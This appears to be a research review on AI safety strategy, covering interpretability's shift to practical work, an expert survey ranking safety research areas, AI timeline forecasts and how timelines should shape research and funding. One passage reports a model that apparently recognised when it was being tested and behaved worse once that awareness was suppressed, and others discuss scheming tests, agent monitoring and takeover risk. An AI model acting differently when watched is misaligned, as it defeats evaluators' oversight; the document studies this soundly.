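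DeepMind's team then changed direction. Nanda and colleagues now advise researchers to choose a task on today's models that stands in for a future problem, and to try the simplest methods first. In open-ended exploration, they aim to see promising signs within two weeks and otherwise drop the idea. They want their work to be useful within about ten years. They would still want quick feedback if very advanced AI were twenty years away, because they think long-term progress mostly comes in short steps.

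Their best example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They derived the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues admit that the subtraction itself might have made the model behave badly, though they don't think it did.

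Four days after their post, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He mainly argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works can better judge when it will stop working. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model using more than two dozen components with over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

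The comparison unfairly favours the newer work, because Gao's team trained special models that were easier to understand, whereas the earlier researchers explained an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but expects the technique to extend to existing models. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He sees this as plenty of room to improve, but a sceptic could reasonably see it as a sign that the goal is far away. One commenter thought full understanding was impossible even in principle, since a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind.

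Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had turned from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. He gives mostly practical reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can't rely as much on reading their written reasoning. The company also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved.

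These reasons show that short-term work has become more urgent, not that the ambitious work failed. As with the papers that went largely unread for decades, a few years of disappointing results are weak evidence against a direction that its supporters always expected to be slow. The evidence against one particular tool, sparse autoencoders, is much stronger.

A careful forecaster in 2023 couldn't have known how the technique would compare with linear probes, but could have asked for the comparison. The forecaster could also have read *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which a sceptic published that year. Nanda and colleagues say they learned little in the first six months about whether the technique would deliver what they hoped, and far more once they tried it on practical tasks. They also point out that practical tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only recognises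 open admissions of lying would do very well on an easy test but miss a model that was deliberately deceiving people.

### What 53 experts thought in early 2025

O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey between December 2024 and March 2025. They mostly invited people who had written the papers that their list cited as examples of each area, and about one in ten of the 515 replied. The harm in the importance question was AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage, and the $10 million in the tractability question had to bring measurable progress within two years. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings and ranked the 76 areas that at least three people had rated on both questions. These are the top five, followed by some that bear on the cases above:

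| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for dangerous knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
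| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

The exact order means little, because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, the area would have come third. The experts' broad preference for practical testing and monitoring over theory is more believable. But judging tractability over two years was bound to count against research that takes longer, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

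Experts agreed most in their ratings of research on detecting abilities that a model has but doesn't show (variance 0.29). They disagreed most about AI designs that people can verify (2.80) and about features and circuits (2.56). The seven ratings of the importance of features and circuits had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average was 3.43, but some experts thought this work matters a great deal and others thought it hardly matters. Some have proposed that grant panels back dissenters, and a funder who wanted to do that might start with features and circuits.

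Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area high marks on both questions. This is unsurprising because they were asked to rate their own specialities, though O'Brien and colleagues see it as a sign of broad optimism. Too few experts on fairness, privacy and ethics took part for any area under those headings to be ranked, so the survey can't help settle whether present harms should come first. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research also had too few ratings to be ranked.

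The ranking records what the surveyed experts believed in early 2025, and nobody has tested it as a forecast. It includes no dates or probabilities, so no result could prove it wrong. If areas near the top later produce more useful work, that could be because funders read the survey and gave those areas more money. The high rank for applying interpretability methods matches what DeepMind and Anthropic went on to do, but the experts may have shared an opinion that was already spreading through the field.

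A lottery among good proposals from the top and the middle of the list would help show whether such rankings predict anything. It would be much cheaper to ask the same experts for checkable predictions, such as the chance that before 2029 a major developer will delay a model because of a particular kind of test. Asking a similar question in 2017 about human feedback would have shown who expected it to reach a commercial product, and how soon.

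## How uncertain is the pace of AI progress?

The experts who rated research areas in early 2025 gave no dates, but many other people have published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Their central estimates range from 2028 to 2050, partly because the dates refer to different milestones. But forecasters also disagree about how to estimate a date from past progress and how much AI will speed up its own development.

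### Different milestones

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also reports Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress is extremely fast.

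The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, also forecasts an earlier milestone it calls the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the strictest definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It reports the dates that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave for AGI. To qualify, a system must be on sale and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also cost no more than five times as much as those professionals.

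| Forecast | Milestone | Made in | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | – |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports it | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Early 2026 | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 (80%) |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Early 2026 | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away (80%) |
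| Panel, superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 | – |
| Panel, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (50%) |

The panel's dates assume that AGI comes this century, so they are earlier than the experts' forecasts without that assumption. The median expert gave AGI this century an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the experts' chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057, when 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). They give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, whereas Ord gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2038.

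Some of that difference could disappear if everyone forecast the same thing. A single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the panel's milestone, even if AI had already doubled the rate of scientific progress. The panel's question also depends on when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, and they may take a while to be convinced.

Even one forecaster's definition can cover several events. Ord gives three examples of a transformative change: AI that could take over, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the global rate of technological progress. One commenter found it plausible that AI able to take over would come years after the other two. Another replied that AI would be doing most AI research by the time those two arrived, so AI able to take over would soon follow.

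Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. In its latest update, the AI Futures Project says its dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it would therefore expect somewhat later Automated Coder dates.

The disagreement used to be much wider. Ord cites the researcher Helen Toner, who points out that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected advanced AI in ten or twenty years, which is what many people with "long" timelines expect now. As an example of a long timeline, Ord gives that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

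### Turning a trend into a date

Many forecasts start from a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model takes. METR gives each model more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of this form:

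Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ H)^b)

*H* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours will succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks.

METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, which means a doubling every three and a half months or so. To see how much this matters, suppose that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, which is Kokotajlo's current guess. METR's newest listed measurement, from May 2026, is 3.1 hours, so the horizon has to double a little over nine times:

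2,000 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 645 ≈ 2^9.3

At seven months per doubling, that takes until late 2031. At four months, Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time, it takes until mid-2029. Kokotajlo's own date is even earlier, partly because doublings can get faster in the AI Futures Project's model.

Nobody knows whether a time horizon of one working year is the right requirement for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo previously required three years, but changed his mind because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The change removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace. The AI Futures Project admits that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, since a model might complete very long benchmark tasks and still be unable to replace a team of engineers.

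The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval spans about fifteen months of progress. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remaining tasks could show its limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

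The fast pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that it depends on companies using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing as quickly, so progress should slow in 2026 or 2027.

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

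Months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows below change one guess at a time:

| Change to Kokotajlo's guesses | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
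| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 |

The endpoint matters little, which is an advantage over time horizons, but present uplift matters a lot. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, and 1.04 is the low end of an earlier METR study. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR thought that study's results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

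A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods give similar dates, which has made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But they aren't fully independent, because each estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs, and the forecasters then use the same model to predict when companies will have that much. An error in that prediction would affect all three dates. The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves, and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

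Simpler models can give later dates. In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures Project's approach to a model with eight parameters. The summary in METR's *Notes* gives about 2032 as the date when 99% of AI research and development is automated.

### How much the forecasts have moved

Many published AI forecasts moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but the longer-term trend is strongly towards earlier dates. Ord says the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, went from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the expected wait for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

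Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. A few years ago, his median for AI that could replace people in 99% of remote jobs was 2027. His timelines had lengthened somewhat by the time AI 2027 came out. At the end of 2025, his median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and three months later it was mid-2028. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 over those three months.

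The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the change, including that new models had continued the fast trend and that it now estimated a shorter doubling time for that trend. Its dates for AI as good as top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier. Ord wrote shortly before this, so the median of 2030 he reports for Kokotajlo is out of date, and the new median is probably around 2029. The group's latest update moved its dates slightly earlier again.

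A change of eighteen months in a single quarter is small compared with an 80% interval of more than twenty years, though it looks alarming to anyone who has planned around one particular year. Forecasters should also change their minds when they get new evidence, and a good forecaster can't know in advance which way the next change will go. But the reversals are a good reason not to base a ten-year research programme on the latest median forecast.

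The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has changed its mind more slowly. It twice forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts that have come due

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of its 172 questions to have known answers. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI went on to achieve:

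| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. They weren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. It's fairer to count the forecasters' error as one large mistake about the pace of AI progress than as four separate mistakes.

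The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but it's hard to say whether this was because they knew more about it. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

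Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat the formula. These results support extending trends over short periods more than they support extending them until AI reaches a level nobody has yet seen.

The tournament also could not show whose long-range views to trust, because people who did well on the short-run questions were just as worried about long-term risks as people who did badly. Asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%.

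A newer forecast looks too cautious as well. When the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey began on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to both year-end predictions.

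The latest entry in METR's list is still the one from May, at 3.1 hours, which is slightly below both predictions. Better models have since appeared. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* discusses attempts to infer their horizons from other benchmarks, and its ratios imply an 80% horizon of roughly six to nine hours by autumn 2026. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the inferred figures are right, both forecasts were years too late.

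Forecasts of very fast progress have tended to be too early. The AI Futures Project estimates that real progress has gone at 70–90% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, depending on which measures it counts and how it combines them. The group is assessing its own forecast, but it does record failures. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and gives them high priority by mid-2026, and the group sees no sign that this has happened. As Wise found with much older predictions, the technical changes were easier to foresee than people's responses to them.

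Anthropic made an even bolder prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would, among other things, match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That date is now close, and people will probably argue about how strictly to apply the definition.

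### How much AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

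The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

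This surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, who extended Anthropic's internal trend and found it plausible that the company's research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

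Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

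METR lists reasons its figure could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

Estimates based on researchers' own productivity are less reliable. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective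 output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Part of the acceleration may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures. The best explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI released its first one in late 2024, so METR's comparison period includes both kinds of model, and some of the later speed-up could come from the switch to reasoning models. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

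For a forecaster, the most important question is whether the pace will keep rising. Suppose a milestone is twelve years away at the old pace. This is how long it would take under different assumptions:

| Pace of progress | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 |
| 1.3 times the old pace | 9.2 |
| Twice the old pace | 6 |
| Three times the old pace | 4 |
| Twice the old pace now, then doubling every year | 2.4 |

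METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3, produces dates about five years apart. But two people who agree that the pace has doubled can still reach dates more than three years apart if only one of them expects it to stay doubled. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

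Naam's main objection is that benchmarks no longer reflect real work. After Naam's adjustments for unclear instructions and faulty tools, OpenAI's models could do internal tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's could do tasks that take about 9 minutes, both at 80% reliability. The task lengths inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends imply, so the gap between the two kinds of horizon is widening. If both were growing equally fast, the gap wouldn't matter much, because a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or twenty months at four months each. The slower real-world growth is the most direct evidence against the shortest timelines, but the data cover only a few months, and staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length,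 which would hide some of the improvement. AI could also speed up research considerably by doing thousands of fifteen-minute tasks.

### Broad or narrow?

Ord thinks people shouldn't pick a side in the debate between short and long timelines. His first argument is that well-informed people with different expertise have disagreed for years, and nobody can judge all their evidence. A confident forecast implies that almost everyone who disagrees has misjudged the evidence, though in an argument between equals the other side is right about half the time.

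Combining the views of people who disagree gives a wider distribution than their typical forecast. If each forecaster gets equal weight, then:

Variance of combined forecast = average of the variances + variance of the means

If three forecasters expect AI in 4, 10 and 20 years, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, averaging their probability distributions gives a combined forecast with a standard deviation of about 8.3 years. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to average the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and another researcher, Ajeya Cotra, in this way.

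Ord also argues that many of these people are already very uncertain. Kokotajlo's forecast peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI as good as top experts will exist by then, and about a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Summarizing this forecast as "four years", the time to its median, would lead most people to expect three to five years. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the whole forecast would conclude that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now.

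Ord also thinks some of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person might say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are consistent with Ord's forecast, which gives about a one-in-five chance of such a transformation in the next five years.

Some people who replied to Ord thought he had accepted uncertainty too easily. One argued that he should have narrowed his estimate at least as far as Lifland's, because the sources behind longer timelines are weak. Cotra's early estimate has been heavily criticized, and the commenter thought that Erdil's argument from revenue per chip doesn't apply to AI systems that don't exist yet. Another commenter pointed out that Ord's median was only two or three years later than Lifland's, so the two disagree mostly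 about the spread.

Greenblatt agreed that the distribution should be wide, but put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts' views into account widens his forecast a bit and makes its median later, though he doesn't think this makes much difference. That milestone would probably come before Ord's, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. (What a researcher should do with such odds is a separate question.)

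The objection to Ord has some merit, because averaging experts' views gives weight to bad arguments along with good ones. A long timeline that depends on an assumption that has turned out to be false should count for less, even if the forecaster hasn't revised it. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, gave too little weight as a group to rapid progress.

The record of careful modelling so far doesn't justify a narrow forecast. The AI Futures Project's previous model gave a median of December 2028 for a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder. Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and now thinks the later date looks better. Another forecaster in the group made a similar correction to the new model, lowering its probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

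Modelling can probably narrow the date of an Automated Coder more than the date of transformative AI. Forecasters can track coding month by month, but they have far less evidence about how quickly better software engineering speeds up science, or what governments will do in the meantime. METR's finding, which came after Ord's forecast, is a good reason to give more probability to the next few years than he did. It's a much weaker reason to rule out the 2040s, since anyone who forecasts a date that late already assumes that something, such as an obstacle in research or a deliberate slowdown, will interrupt the present trend.

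## Which AI timeline should safety research be aimed at?

A broad forecast includes many possible arrival dates for transformative AI, and different dates call for different research. A method that takes ten years to develop is no help if transformative AI arrives in three, and a quick fix for today's models may be obsolete if it arrives in twenty. To choose between them, a researcher has to consider how likely each date is and how much good the work would do if AI arrived then, which people in the field call leverage. The work's expected impact is probability times leverage, added up over the possible dates.

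### Two projects and two forecasts

Suppose that results count only if they arrive before transformative AI. Project A takes two years and is worth 1. Project B costs the same in total, takes eight years and is worth 2. To get a project's expected value, we multiply its payoff by the chance that AI won't have arrived when it finishes:

| | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI within two years | 20% | 10% |
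| Chance of AI within eight years | 70% | 30% |
| Value of A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Value of B | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Payoff B needs to match A | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Neither forecast is extreme, but they rank the projects in opposite orders. The last row divides A's chance of being in time by B's.

These figures give every arrival date equal leverage. Now suppose that a result does *w* times as much good if AI arrives between years two and eight as it does if AI arrives later, perhaps because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. A is ready in both cases but B only in the later one, so the payoff that B needs becomes:

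Break-even payoff = (w × chance of AI in years 2–8 + chance of AI after year 8) ÷ chance of AI after year 8

| Extra weight on early arrival (w) | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

Under the late forecast, B is still slightly better at a weight of 3, and A is better only above 3.5. The chance that AI arrives within two years doesn't affect the comparison, because neither project would be ready. Someone who thinks next year will be decisive therefore has a reason to look for work that takes a few months, but no extra reason to prefer a two-year project to an eight-year one.

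The comparison also depends on what else the researcher could do. If each project occupies one person full-time, a researcher could finish four two-year projects in the time B takes. If the chance of AI rises steadily between years two and eight, the four together are worth 2.2 under the early forecast and 3.2 under the late one. To match them, B would need a payoff of 7.3 under the early forecast or 4.6 under the late one.

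But the example assumes that A stays fully useful no matter how late AI arrives. If A is so closely tailored to today's models that it loses half its value after year eight, then at equal leverage B needs a payoff of only 2.2 under the early forecast and 0.8 under the late one.

### The case for aiming early

In his reply to *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt argues that most people should focus on short timelines even if the forecast is broad. His odds (25% within two and a half years and 50% within five) give only modest support for this, because a five-year project needs to be just 1.5 times as valuable, if finished in time, to match one that takes half as long. His advice therefore depends heavily on work having more leverage if timelines are short.

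He gives several reasons to think leverage is higher when AI comes soon. The problem is more neglected now than it will be later, and researchers can target their work better because less will have changed. He also thinks people reason more practically about near events. And he expects work for short timelines to carry over fairly well if AI takes longer, but work for long timelines to be less useful if AI comes soon. In the example, he would expect A to keep most of its value.

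Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that it's easier to switch from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones than the other way round, because if AI arrives later than expected, there is time to make a new plan. This is a good reason to put off long-timeline work that can wait, but not work whose steps have to happen in sequence. Delaney says this includes building a community and perhaps reaching some international agreements.

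Greenblatt's remaining reason for aiming at short timelines is that they are riskier, and he admits that this depends on his views about the risk. Delaney explains that risk can favour either choice. Someone who expects things to go well will find most of the danger in unusually short timelines and should work on those, while someone who expects disaster might think that only long timelines offer much hope and should therefore focus on them.

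Delaney refers to a model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. On such a curve, a little extra effort raises the chance of success, *p*, in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*). Effort matters most when the odds are even and very little when success or failure is nearly certain. Here are two invented sets of beliefs:

| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI comes soon | If AI comes late | Where extra effort does more |
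|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 95% | Soon, by 4.4 times |
| Pessimist | 5% | 30% | Late, by 4.4 times |

The optimist and the pessimist agree that early AI is more dangerous, but they should aim at different timelines even if they also agree about every date. The factor of 4.4 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real curve.

Delaney lists other reasons to aim later. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years, and a future US government may be more willing to regulate AI than the present one. Delaney finds the reasons for aiming early slightly stronger and tentatively suggests aiming for the 30th percentile of one's own forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is about three years away for Greenblatt. It was about seven years away for Ord when he wrote, though he was forecasting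 a more demanding milestone. Both figures assume that the chance rises steadily between the dates they gave. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic because, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

### 2027, 2035 or 2045?

The most detailed comparison of leverage is in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. They imagine that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and set aside how likely each date is. They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future:

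Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of an AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Alignment research mainly reduces the risk of AI takeover. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power improves the future we get if there is no AI takeover. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, and the future would then be worth 0.3 on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.003 to the expected value of the future, while raising the value of a future without takeover by 0.01 adds 0.008.

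Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Many arguments about timelines leave this out and are based only on how far people can reduce the risk. Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of that future by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe derails civilisation, that enough people with good values have power, and that those people reason well and manage to cooperate with others.

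| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current US lab | Probably the US, possibly China | The US or China, about equally |
| Society's experience of AI | Limited | A decade of wide use | Deep integration |
| Progress after automation | Fastest | Slower | Probably slowest |
| Value of the future, Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future, MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

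Both put the highest value on 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, they worry most about power falling into very few hands, and if it arrives in 2045, about the influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. One of the table's figures seems to be wrong, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it cuts 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order.

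The comparison between 2027 and 2035 is much less secure. Almost all of 2035's advantage comes from the last two probabilities, about people's values and how well they reason and cooperate. Without those two, the advantage shrinks to 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor describes the numbers for both probabilities as guesses, and MacAskill was particularly unsure of the last one. They say they could easily have found the value highest for 2027 if they had made the estimates on a different day. They consider the formula more important than the numbers.

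If we accept the numbers anyway, a researcher has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 scenario. Taylor and MacAskill think well-informed people who can start work immediately plausibly meet this condition. Such people are scarce if AI comes soon, because there is no time to train others.

The probability of each date can still reverse the answer. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk by two percentage points if the date is 2027 and by one point if it is 2035. On Taylor's figures, leverage is about 1.6 times as high for 2027, so 2035 is the better target if it is twice as likely. The scenarios also go out of date. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Taylor and MacAskill published the note in January 2026, and it is now about one year away.

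The answer is different for funders because money is hard to spend well quickly. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. They say effective altruists' resources have historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply them by two to six, though other funders will probably have taken some of the best opportunities by then. They suggest funders trying to prevent a takeover should focus mostly on dates close to 2035.

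That doesn't mean funders should save everything until then. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled the choice between spending and investing, and tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. The two pieces of advice are compatible at the low end of the recommended range. A fund that spends 5% a year and earns nothing on the rest still has two-thirds of its money after eight years, but at 35% it has only 3%. In most cases, the best schedule in the model was only 5–15% better than spending just the interest, so the timing may matter less than the argument about it suggests.

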